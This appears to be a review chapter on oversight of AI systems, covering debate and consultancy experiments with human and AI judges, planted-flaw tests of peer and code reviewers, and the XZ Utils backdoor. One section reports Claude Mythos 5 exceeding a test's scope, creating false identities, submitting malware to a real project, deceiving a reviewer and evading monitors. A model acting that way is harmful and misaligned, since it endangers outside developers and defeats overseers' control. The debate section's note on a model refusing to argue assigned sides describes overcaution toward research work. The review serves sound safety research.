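Persuasive skill helps both debaters, but it seems to help the honest one more. In these stories, the most convincing quotations usually support the right answer, and skilled debaters are better at finding them. Skill also helps a dishonest debater choose what to leave out, but this is of little use when the opponent can quote the missing passages.

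The evidence from human judges is thinner. Khan and colleagues tested human judges with two weaker debaters, built on GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, and the judges were less accurate than with GPT-4-Turbo. But they were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, although AI judges had rated one much more persuasive than the other, so human judges' accuracy may not rise steadily with debaters' persuasiveness. Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared GPT-4 with human experts, who were more skilful. Judges were more accurate with the human experts in debate (84% against 78%) but less accurate with them in consultancy (74% against 80%).

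### The earlier experiments that found no benefit

Some of the same researchers had already tested debate on QuALITY twice without success. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave online workers 90 seconds with the story. Some also saw short quotations chosen to support each answer, and others saw the quotations and written arguments for both sides. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not.

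The arguments in that study did not respond to each other, so the team added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Selected judges again had the story in front of them, with up to five minutes per judgement. Those who saw only the story and quotations answered 75% of questions correctly. Those who also read the arguments answered 73% correctly before the rebuttals and 72% after them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

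Michael and colleagues give three possible reasons why their experiment succeeded. The judges could not skim the story, so they had to depend on the debaters. The judges could also ask questions. Finally, the debates had no fixed end, so a liar always had to expect another rebuttal. Later results from Khan and colleagues make the last two reasons less likely, because judges there did just as well in debates with exactly three rounds and no questions from the judges.

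The choice of comparison probably matters as well. The Parrish experiments compared judges who read the arguments with judges who had only the story and quotations from both sides. They therefore measured the value of arguments to somebody who already had both experts' evidence. The later experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge has only the quotations that one side chooses to share, so they measured the value of hearing from a second expert. In an extra test by Khan and colleagues, an AI judge was much more accurate when the debaters could only quote than when they could also argue, because arguments helped the liar. The benefit of debate in these experiments may come mostly from the quotations.

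### An easy baseline to beat

Nobody would choose to consult an expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time, and a judge who trusts one completely does no better than guessing. Michael and colleagues used this design because it gives the judge the same starting odds as a debate, and because it represents a worst case of training AI models on human approval, in which a model learns to sound right whether or not it is.

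*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that in ordinary use, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. But that model has chosen its answer and is usually right more than half the time. A person who always believed a model that was right 84% of the time would be as accurate as the judges of human debates in the study by Michael and colleagues. Khan and colleagues found that an AI judge with the full story scored 92.5%, more than their human judges achieved through debate, so simply trusting an honest model that read equally well would probably have worked better than debate.

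In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger (2024) compares standard consultancy to a one-round debate with one side removed at random, and argues that beating standard consultancy proves little. He recommends open consultancy, where the expert chooses which side to argue, as the tougher comparison. Recchia and colleagues later made the same recommendation.

Roger's argument applies even to a secretly hostile expert. If training rewards a model only for convincing the judge, and the truth is easier to argue for, the model will choose the truth, whatever its motives. A commenter objected that a judge who hears only one side may find a false answer just as convincing. On a question where the lie is more convincing, a hostile model would choose the lie every time, while randomly assigning it a side would make it defend the truth half the time.

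A fairer version of consultancy also narrows the gap between debate and consultancy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) gave an AI judge two separate consultancies, one for each answer, with neither expert seeing the other's case. This removed most of debate's advantage over a single consultancy, so much of that advantage must come from hearing both sides, with rebuttals adding only a little.

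### The gap that debate closed

These judges lacked information that the experts had. Two opposing experts are well suited to supplying it because each has a reason to quote what the other leaves out. They can do this by quoting very little of the text. In the human debates, judges saw an average of only 3.5% of the story.

Debate worked under favourable conditions. Both debaters had read everything, and the judge could trust the quotations because software checked their wording. The debaters still chose which passages to quote, so each quotation was only partly an independent check. Khan and colleagues note that without verified quotations, a liar could invent a different story. The researchers also made the experts opponents. Two AI models that cooperated with each other could both leave out the same evidence.

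Courts in common-law countries also rely on opponents to bring out the evidence, usually in less favourable conditions. Michael and colleagues cite critics who say that the more skilful advocate may win, that prosecutors often have more money and better access to evidence, and that each side can keep evidence secret until the trial. Two copies of the same AI model would be equally skilful advocates, but both would still need access to the same records.

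The judges in these experiments lacked access to the story, not the knowledge to understand it. Any of them could have read it in about half an hour and answered the question without help, and they needed no training to see what a planted invoice meant. Khan and colleagues also gave a weaker AI judge the same material as stronger debaters, so that it lacked only ability, and debate did not help. That judge was Claude 2, now long outdated, and newer work such as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) has revisited the question. A genuine quotation from a surgical textbook may not settle a dispute for a human judge with no medical training, who still has to work out whether it applies to the case.

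## Human and AI judges of debates on unfamiliar subjects

By late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI were looking for ways to get correct answers from experts when the people judging them know little about the subject (*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*). Later experiments had such people judge AI debaters.

### Non-programmers judging code

A group at New York University wanted a very wide knowledge gap, so it asked people with no programming experience to judge claims about computer code. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots. The judge saw a short Python function, an input, and two possible outputs, one of which was right. In a debate, two AI models each defended one output, and in a consultancy, a single model defended an output picked at random. Judges could also use a search engine to check what the models told them about Python.

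Five people took part, all of whom had worked on the experiments by Khan and colleagues. Each pilot used only four questions.

| Correct verdicts | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot 1: easier questions, GPT-4-Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Pilot 2: harder questions, Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

There were too few sessions for consultancy's small lead to show that it works better than debate. The high consultancy scores worried the team. The team had included consultancy partly to check the test itself, because a model that could exploit the judges' ignorance should often have fooled them when it argued for a wrong answer. The model almost never fooled them this way, so the judges had not faced the danger that debate is supposed to guard against.

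One function counts the sentences in a text that begin with the word "I", so it returns 0 for "Hello world". A consultant who had to defend the answer 1 appealed to the function's "abstract evaluative condition" and its "metaphorical analysis" of how sentences begin, which the judge found suspicious without needing to know Python. In another session, a debater stated that even numbers are more likely to be palindromes (numbers that read the same backwards) and called the statement incorrect a turn later. One judge got the answer by working through the code by hand, so the knowledge gap was also narrower than the team had intended.

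The models argued badly for wrong answers partly because of their safety training. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, refused to help whenever the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched sides and defended the right answer. The team removed the hints and gave the dishonest model a doctored record of the program's steps, but this made little difference. Harder questions reduced the refusals, but the honest models also made more mistakes on them. Models may generally argue less persuasively for positions they don't hold. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found this on subjective questions.

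The second pilot also had very few dishonest consultants. On average, judges gave the right answer a probability of 65.6% after hearing an honest consultant, 87.5% after a dishonest one and 70% overall. These averages imply that eight of the ten consultants were honest. The two dishonest ones were so unconvincing that judges were more confident in the right answer after hearing them than after hearing the honest ones.

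Judges made about one or two searches per session and sometimes searched for the name of a variable, which the programmer had made up. This also discouraged the team. A competent liar could invent consistent but false rules for Python, and judges could expose them only by comparing them with the real rules. A commenter suggested that judges could ask both models what to search for.

The team dropped the project but did not count the result as evidence against debate. It concluded that such experiments need models that can mislead people persuasively, which might require special training. Tests of weak AI auditors also need to check that the model under audit can deceive persuasively, since a high detection rate is little evidence of a good auditor if the model deceives poorly.

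### Claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people already had strong opinions. Judges decided whether each claim was true. One claim was that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific papers. The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and picked as judges 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

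Two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, debated each claim for three rounds and answered the judge's questions. They could cite web pages that supported their side, some factual and some containing misinformation. The judges could not see these pages, so they had less information than the debaters as well as less knowledge.

| Accuracy, before → after | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
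| Judges with mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues put the benefit of debate at 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, measured as the gap between final accuracy in debate and in consultancy. Compared with their own starting accuracy, both groups gained about seven points from debate. The benefits differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics, if anything, more accurate. The 4.7-point gap for sceptics could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

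The consultancies again work as a planted-flaw test. Rahman and colleagues give enough detail to calculate that judges rejected the consultant's answer in 86 of the 230 sessions where it was wrong, a detection rate of 37%. Judges also rejected it in 35 of the 218 sessions where it was right, a false-alarm rate of 16%. In the New York University experiment with hidden stories, judges caught 60% of the lies. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, 61% of the judges who met a dishonest consultant had the right answer beforehand, so many of them would have done better to keep it.

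Sceptics caught 47% of the dishonest consultants, while mainstream judges caught 29%. Their false alarm rates were similar (18% and 14%). People who distrust official advice may also be slower to believe a chatbot that sounds confident and lists sources, though the study was not designed to test this.

All 68 people judged consultancies first, and the researchers then invited the 51 who had engaged most thoughtfully to judge debates. The chosen judges were no better at the start, but they had more practice by then and may have been better at weighing arguments. Some of debate's ten-point lead over consultancy may therefore be due to this difference in judges.

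Debate also left people with more realistic confidence. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a judge gives their answer and the truth (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Lower is better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, in which they heard from a single consultant. After consultancies, they would have scored better by always saying 50%.

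### Little-known science and technology

Carro and colleagues wanted subjects on which people had weaker opinions, so they picked ten scientific and technical developments, including controlled nuclear fusion, exascale computers and mirror-image versions of biological molecules. For each, they wrote a true general statement, a false one, and ten pairs of more specific statements. One general question was whether humans have ever built reliable supersonic aircraft. A more specific question was what the United States did about commercial supersonic flight in the 1970s. The true answer was that it banned such flights and so held back an existing market, while the false answer was that it funded exploratory research and decided the idea was not viable. Anyone who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked will prefer the false answer.

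Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, argued both sides for three rounds, using at most 100 words a turn. Unlike the debaters in the hidden-text experiments, it had no quotations that software could verify. The researchers told participants not to look anything up.

The five versions of the experiment involved 507 people, of whom only 92 judged the main version of debate and 80 judged consultancies. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, or from 38 right answers to 53. Nineteen people corrected a wrong answer and four abandoned a right one, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .028, corrected for the number of tests). Consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after), while judges' average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

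The evidence that people improved is stronger than the evidence that they became reliable. The debate judges started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended with 53 of 92 answers right, a score that someone tossing a coin would match or beat about 9% of the time. People who began with the true general belief went from 62% to 70% correct. Those who began with the false belief went from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong after reading a debate in which one side had told them the truth.

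Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. They scored 58%, almost the same as the people who answered the question they had read about. They may have learned something general about the topic, but their score was not significantly better than guessing.

### Whether AI judges gain less than people

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges. The table covers the five larger models when they had no instructions about what to believe. The counts come from the percentages in the paper.

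| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
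| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

The paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is too sweeping for these figures, because debate seems to help some models and harm others. GPT-5.2 gained 11 right answers and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 12. The gain is just inside the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance (p = .044) and the loss just outside it (p = .068), a difference too small to justify treating one as real and the other as noise. The other three models changed less, and none significantly.

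The AI judges also had much less room to improve, because they already knew most of the answers. Three of the five corrected a larger share of their mistakes than people did, but they had few mistakes to correct and many right answers to lose. Suppose debate affected every judge as it affected the people, correcting 35% of wrong answers and making 11% of right ones wrong. A judge who started at 85% accuracy would then drop to about 81%, close to what happened to Claude Sonnet 4. The calculation may overstate the drop for people, since somebody who knew more would presumably hold on to right answers more firmly. But it shows that much the same behaviour can raise accuracy from 41% and lower it from 85%.

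The title fits small models better. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, which anyone can download and run, started with accuracy between 68% and 74%. They lost between 10 and 25 points, though at the human rates of correction they would have improved slightly. Only Gemma's fall, from 72% to 48%, was statistically significant. Much of the problem came from the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83% of the time when the true side appeared first and 42% when it appeared second. A developer could catch this fault by showing the judge each debate in both orders and discarding any verdict that changed.

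These small models are also the study's closest match to a weak overseer. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the larger judges were not much less capable than the debater, and that a wider gap might have produced different results.

### Beliefs that people hold and beliefs that models receive

People came to the experiment with their own mistaken beliefs, but the larger AI models were mostly correct from the start. To give the models a comparable starting point, Carro and colleagues told half of the AI judges to adopt the true general belief and half the false one. This lowered their average accuracy before the debate to between 50% and 54%.

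Two models then improved significantly, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o from 54% to 61%. The other three hardly changed on average, but two of them did better when they had the true belief and worse when they had the false one. GPT-5.2 went from 86% to 99% in the first case and from 17% to 6% in the second, and Claude Sonnet 4's changes were smaller.

A fall from 17% to 6% is hard to interpret. The instructions told the judge to respond "authentically" from its assigned perspective and ignore its general knowledge, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues recognise that these instructions may conflict. A model that kept giving the false answer may have failed to identify the correct side, or it may have identified it and stayed in character. The human participants were not asked to play a role, so the human and AI results do not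 measure the same thing.

Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges beliefs to adopt and got a more encouraging result. They wrote profiles of their human participants, covering age, education, politics and answers to 13 questions about COVID-19, and told GPT-4o to judge debates as the person described in each profile.

| Judge of COVID-19 debates | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
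| GPT-4o, no profile | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no profile | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a profile, unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a profile, known to the debaters | 78.5% |

All of these AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy, Qwen by 19 points. Carro and colleagues found no advantage for debate with Claude Sonnet 4, the only AI judge they tested with both methods. Their AI judges with assigned beliefs finished between 51% and 61%, about level with people. Rahman and colleagues' AI judges with assigned beliefs beat people by eight points.

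Part of the disagreement comes from how relevant the judges' beliefs were to the questions. In the COVID-19 study, sceptics and mainstream judges started with nearly the same accuracy, 62% and 64%, because a view on where the virus came from has little bearing on antibody levels in men. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the false general belief implied the false specific answer, and people who held it started at 20% accuracy. An AI judge playing a vaccine sceptic could therefore answer most questions correctly without leaving its role, but one that had to deny the existence of supersonic aircraft could not.

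The profiles may not have caused the higher scores either. The version with profiles also changed the rules on evidence. Judges had to treat evidence as verified only if it came with a source's web address, challenge claims without one, and look for gaps between the evidence and the conclusion. These rules might help any overseer, whatever its age or politics, and Rahman and colleagues did not test them without the profiles.

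The debaters also differed in what they could add. When GPT-4o debated, it had web pages that the judge could not see, whereas the facts in the study by Carro and colleagues were probably already in the AI judges' training data. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies missing information and less well when it has to change a belief. This would also explain why AI judges gained from the hidden-text debates, though Khan and colleagues found that human judges did even better. In experiments on code and logic, *When does debate help a weak judge?* similarly reports that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

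The COVID-19 study provides little evidence about weaker AI overseers, because GPT-4o was judging copies of itself and only Qwen was clearly less capable than the debaters. The main results for AI judges also omit how many claims they could have classified correctly without a debate. Rahman and colleagues repeated the test with only AI judges on 184 claims about climate change, and again found that a dishonest consultant greatly reduced the judges' accuracy, while accuracy was steadier with debate. But about 80% of those claims were true, so a judge could have scored about 80% by always answering "true".

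Carro and colleagues' study also has a weakness, which is that its answer key may contain mistakes. They wrote the statements from reliable sources but did not ask specialists to check them. One of the "true" general statements is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, which a specialist might well dispute. Mistakes in the key would count against the judges who knew the subject best.

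### Several judges at once

If one judge is unreliable, a developer could ask several and take a vote. Carro and colleagues tried this by sorting people who had read the same debate, but never met, into 72 groups of three afterwards. A simple majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, those figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The 65.3% was the highest accuracy for people in the study, and it represents two more correct groups than a simple majority produced.

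Voting helps when each judge is more likely to be right than wrong and makes different mistakes from the others. Across the experiments that supplied the groups, about 59% of people were right after the debate. Three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time will produce a correct majority about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what happened. But voting also magnifies errors that most members share. In groups where most members had started with the false general belief, even the weighted vote was right only 44% of the time, compared with 86% in the other groups.

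In another version of the experiment, small groups read the debate and then discussed it in a chat room for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% afterwards, but their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

Discussion could make AI judges less accurate. Carro and colleagues put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel, gave them conflicting beliefs and required them to agree. Accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. The drop came from panels in which two of the three copies had the true belief, where accuracy fell from 93% to 82%. Panels of seven copies, tested without the requirement to agree, did no better than panels of three.

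Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models, which improved from 58% to 64%. A developer might therefore get more from several different auditors than from several copies of one. However, Carro and colleagues also told these judges to play people of different genders, religions and political views, so the improvement may not have come from mixing models.

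## Reviewers looking for hidden flaws in research papers and code

The judges in the debate experiments chose between two answers already written for them. Reviewers of research papers or computer programs have a harder job, because nobody tells them where to look for a flaw and there may not be one. But they often know the subject about as well as the people whose work they check, so tests that plant flaws in the work show how much overseers miss even without a large knowledge gap.

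### Errors planted in medical papers

Researchers at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, have run two large tests on its peer reviewers, the outside experts who advise the editor on whether to publish a submitted paper. In the first, described in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) inserted eight errors into a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two errors. None found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*.

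The study mainly tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference to the number of errors they found, and the group averages ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1.

The second test measured the effect of training. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned 607 reviewers to attend a workshop, use a self-taught training package or receive no training. The reviewers were each due to review three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) later checked the reviews to see which errors the reviewers had found.

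| Paper | Reviewers | Major errors found, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| First, before training | Everyone | 2.6 |
| Second, soon after training | The two trained groups | 3.1 and 3.0 |
| Second, soon after training | Untrained group | 2.1 |
| Third, six months later | Everyone | 3.0 |

Training was worth about one extra error in nine, and six months later the trained reviewers no longer had a clear advantage.

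But 76% of the untrained reviewers recommended rejecting the second paper, although on average they had found less than a quarter of its major errors. One serious error can be enough to reject a paper, so a reviewer who misses most of the errors may still give the right advice. A paper with only one error would be much more likely to get through. Trained reviewers recommended rejection even more often (92% and 84%), but it is hard to say how far this reflects better judgement, because every paper in the trial had planted errors and there was no way to measure false alarms.

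### How much an equal misses

The reviewers came from the journal's own list and knew roughly as much as the authors. The errors were in the text, so reviewers could find them without seeing any other documents. A gap in knowledge or information therefore doesn't explain most of the misses. Reviewers probably missed errors because they are busy, journals seldom pay them, and few people expect to find nine major errors in a colleague's paper.

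Reviewers as expert as the people whose work they checked therefore found roughly 25% to 33% of the errors under normal working conditions. Less expert reviewers working the same way would presumably find fewer.

The true figure for equals could be somewhat higher, because a reviewer who has found two fatal errors may not bother to list a third. The planted errors may also have been unusually hard to spot, though real papers give little sign of this. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites research in which peer reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of clinical trials. (Leaving out a detail that readers need is a different kind of fault from using a bad method, so the two rates are only loosely comparable.)

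In *What Makes a Good Reviewer and a Good Review for a General Medical Journal?*, Black, van Rooyen and colleagues (1998) looked for traits that could help editors choose good reviewers. They used 690 reviews written for the *BMJ*. Two editors rated each review, and the manuscript's author rated many of them too. Together, the reviewer traits they recorded explained only 8% of the variation in quality. Training in epidemiology or statistics was the only trait associated with higher ratings from both editors and authors. Editors also gave higher ratings to younger reviewers, while authors gave lower ratings to members of editorial boards. Reviews improved with the time spent on them, but only up to three hours.

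These ratings measured the quality of reviews rather than the number of errors found, but seniority still seems to be a poor guide to who reviews well. *Peer Review* reports that Callaham and Tercier (2007) found no type of formal training or experience that predicted a reviewer's performance, and that they suggested journals routinely rate their reviewers instead. The same advice would suit a developer choosing an AI auditor, because a model's general ability may only weakly predict how well it finds flaws. The developer can test this by planting flaws and counting how many the model finds.

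### Security holes in a web application

Programmers review each other's code in much the same way before adding it to a product. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 freelance developers to look for security holes in a small web application with seven known ones. The developers found 2.3 on average, or 33%, and nobody found all seven.

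More experienced developers were not reliably better reviewers. Developers who reported more real security holes also tended to report more false ones, so the good reviewers may have done better partly because they reported suspicions more readily. Unlike the *BMJ* reviewers, these developers knew they were looking for security holes, but they still missed two-thirds of them.

Reviewers do worse when they aren't told to look for security flaws. In an online experiment, 146 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, reviewed code that failed to check what users typed into it, a common and well-understood mistake. Many of those who missed it at first found it after being warned it was there, so they had lacked attention rather than knowledge. But 60 people (41%) could not find it even then. In a similar experiment with 150 people, asking reviewers to concentrate on security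 made them about eight times as likely to find the flaw. Adding a security checklist did not improve results significantly further, even when it was tailored to the code.

A developer could therefore get more from a weak auditor by telling it what to look for, but this only works for kinds of misconduct that someone has anticipated.

More recently, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI model's comments help human reviewers. In the study, 29 experienced developers reviewed programs, sometimes starting from a review that a language model had written. They accepted most of the model's points and concentrated on the parts of the code it had mentioned. They reported a larger number of minor problems than people who worked alone, but not of serious ones, and they saved no time. The model's review guided where they looked, much as GPT-4's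 answer did for people in the study by Recchia and colleagues who read it before doing their research. If the same model had written the code and hidden a flaw in it, its review could have led the developers away from that flaw.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

Nobody stood to gain from the flaws in these tests. Someone who does stand to gain can plant a flaw that reviewers are unlikely to notice, and can also try to influence the reviewers. A dishonest scientist can invent data that look sound on the page. *Peer Review* describes two fraudulent stem cell papers by Hwang Woo-suk that passed peer review at the journal *Science*. The reviewers had seen the manuscripts but not the laboratory work. The fraud came out after an insider spoke to a television programme and readers noticed duplicated photographs.

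The best-known case in software is XZ Utils, a free set of data-compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin, a volunteer, had maintained it for years. In late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. The following year, other accounts, which may have belonged to the same attacker, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over some control. Collin replied that the project was an unpaid hobby and that he had been struggling with his mental health. He gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing official releases.

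In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a *backdoor*, a secret way in that would have let the attacker run commands on affected computers over the internet. The attacker had hidden it outside the source code that people normally read, and got past Collin mainly by doing good work for two years. Collin had reviewed many honest contributions from Jia Tan and had come to trust their sender, who by the time of the release no longer needed his approval for each change.

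Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on database software, found the backdoor by accident while measuring the speed of a test machine. He noticed that login attempts were using too much processing power and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the release. Test versions of several Linux systems already included the backdoor, but it had not reached the stable versions that most organisations use.

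Freund said that he was not a security researcher, but he could see that something was wrong because he started from what the software did on his own machine. The attacker controlled the code but not Freund's timing measurements, so those measurements were an independent check. The discovery also depended on luck, since a backdoor that caused no delay might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Nobody knows how many other projects contain such a backdoor, so the case cannot provide a detection rate.

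### Malicious code from Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, an AI model used some of the same tactics over a few days. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring the hacking skills of several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, by asking them to break into a small simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that usually block dangerous behaviour. The instructions to Mythos 5 also mistakenly listed the intended route as off limits, according to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026).

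After its permitted attempts failed, Mythos 5 detected that a machine in the network was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It looked for a project that the machine might be downloading and chose one whose developers had no connection with the test. It then created an account under a false identity and proposed a change containing malicious code.

According to AISI's report, a human maintainer caught the code and refused it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which draws on reporting by Reuters, says that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had helped by warning the maintainer that the change would install malware. Mythos 5 then altered the change, argued with Demir in public and claimed that the malicious part was left over from private testing. It also used a second account it had created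 to support the change and claim to have reviewed it independently.

Demir did not know that he was arguing with an AI, and the two accounts made him doubt his own conclusion. He ran the code on an isolated system, analysed it with Claude's help, and found that he had been right. The maintainer closed the request for security reasons. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026), Mythos 5 was still pressing for approval when it reached its limit on how much text it could process. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on people being vigilant.

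AISI was overseeing the model too, but nobody there was watching its actions in real time. On 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It examined all 122 runs of the exercise, using automated scans and expert readers, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 by Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

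AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the model's behaviour in October. In AISI's, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack with simulated websites, starting just before the model submitted its code. They added evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm somebody, but even with 16 it carried on attacking in every sample. When the notes also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

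An auditor who interviewed Mythos 5 about its plans might therefore have received the right answers and approved a model that was about to attack. Reading the model's reasoning might not have helped either, because Mythos 5 often concluded on poor grounds that its target was simulated. For example, it inferred that the project's maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning made them look justified.

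Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. When it held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to create an account, rather than the harm it might do. Anthropic's later models made such attempts in 1% of runs or fewer. But they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers could not tell how much the models' behaviour had really improved.

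### One missed flaw can be enough

A reviewer who wants to keep attackers out of a program has to find every hole, because an attacker needs only one. If a program has seven holes, as in the study by Edmundson and colleagues, a reviewer with a 90% chance of finding each one would have only a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of finding them all. That reviewer would be extraordinary by the standards of these experiments. At a more typical 30% for each hole, the chance of finding all seven would be about 1 in 4,600.

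The odds are different if the reviewer is trying to expose somebody who is planting flaws, because finding one may be enough. If an attacker plants ten flaws, each with a 30% chance of being found, there is a 97% chance that the reviewer will find at least one, compared with 30% if the attacker plants only one. A careful attacker will therefore plant few flaws and hide them well, as Jia Tan did. Mythos 5 was less careful. While investigating the malicious change, Demir found that the model had also left hidden instructions for the developer's AI assistant in another of the developer's projects.

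Getting caught must have consequences for the attacker, though. If reviewers catch 90% of malicious changes but the attacker can return each time under a new name, the attacker has a 65% chance of getting at least one change through in ten attempts. AISI reports that Mythos 5 considered taking on a new identity after people challenged its code. An AI developer is better placed than the maintainer of a public project, because it can stop running a model it has caught, whatever names the model has used.

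### Adding more reviewers

Several reviewers should find more flaws together than one finds alone, but how many more depends on whether they miss the same ones. The table assumes that each reviewer finds 30% of flaws on average and that the group reports everything any member finds.

| Reviewers | All flaws equally hard (30% each) | Half easier (50%), half harder (10%) | Half easier (60%), half invisible to everyone |
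|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 47% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 57% | 47% |
| 5 | 83% | 69% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 83% | 50% |

The first column of results comes from multiplying the reviewers' chances of missing a flaw. Two independent reviewers both miss a flaw 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so at least one finds it 51% of the time. With *n* reviewers, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. In the last column, extra reviewers soon find all the easier flaws and then add nothing. If all the reviewers found exactly the same 30% of flaws, even the second would find nothing new.

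Even in the first column, a high average doesn't mean reviewers are likely to find every flaw. Five reviewers would find 83% of flaws on average, but they would have only a 28% chance of finding all seven holes in a program. Ten reviewers would have an 82% chance.

The group should investigate anything that even one reviewer reports, rather than decide by majority vote. Each reviewer usually misses any given flaw, and at least three out of five would find it only 16% of the time, so a majority rule would do worse than one reviewer working alone. Investigating every report produces more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound work, at least one of five independent reviewers will object to 41% of it. This is manageable when someone can test a report quickly, as Demir did by running the code, but much less so when each objection leads to another long argument.

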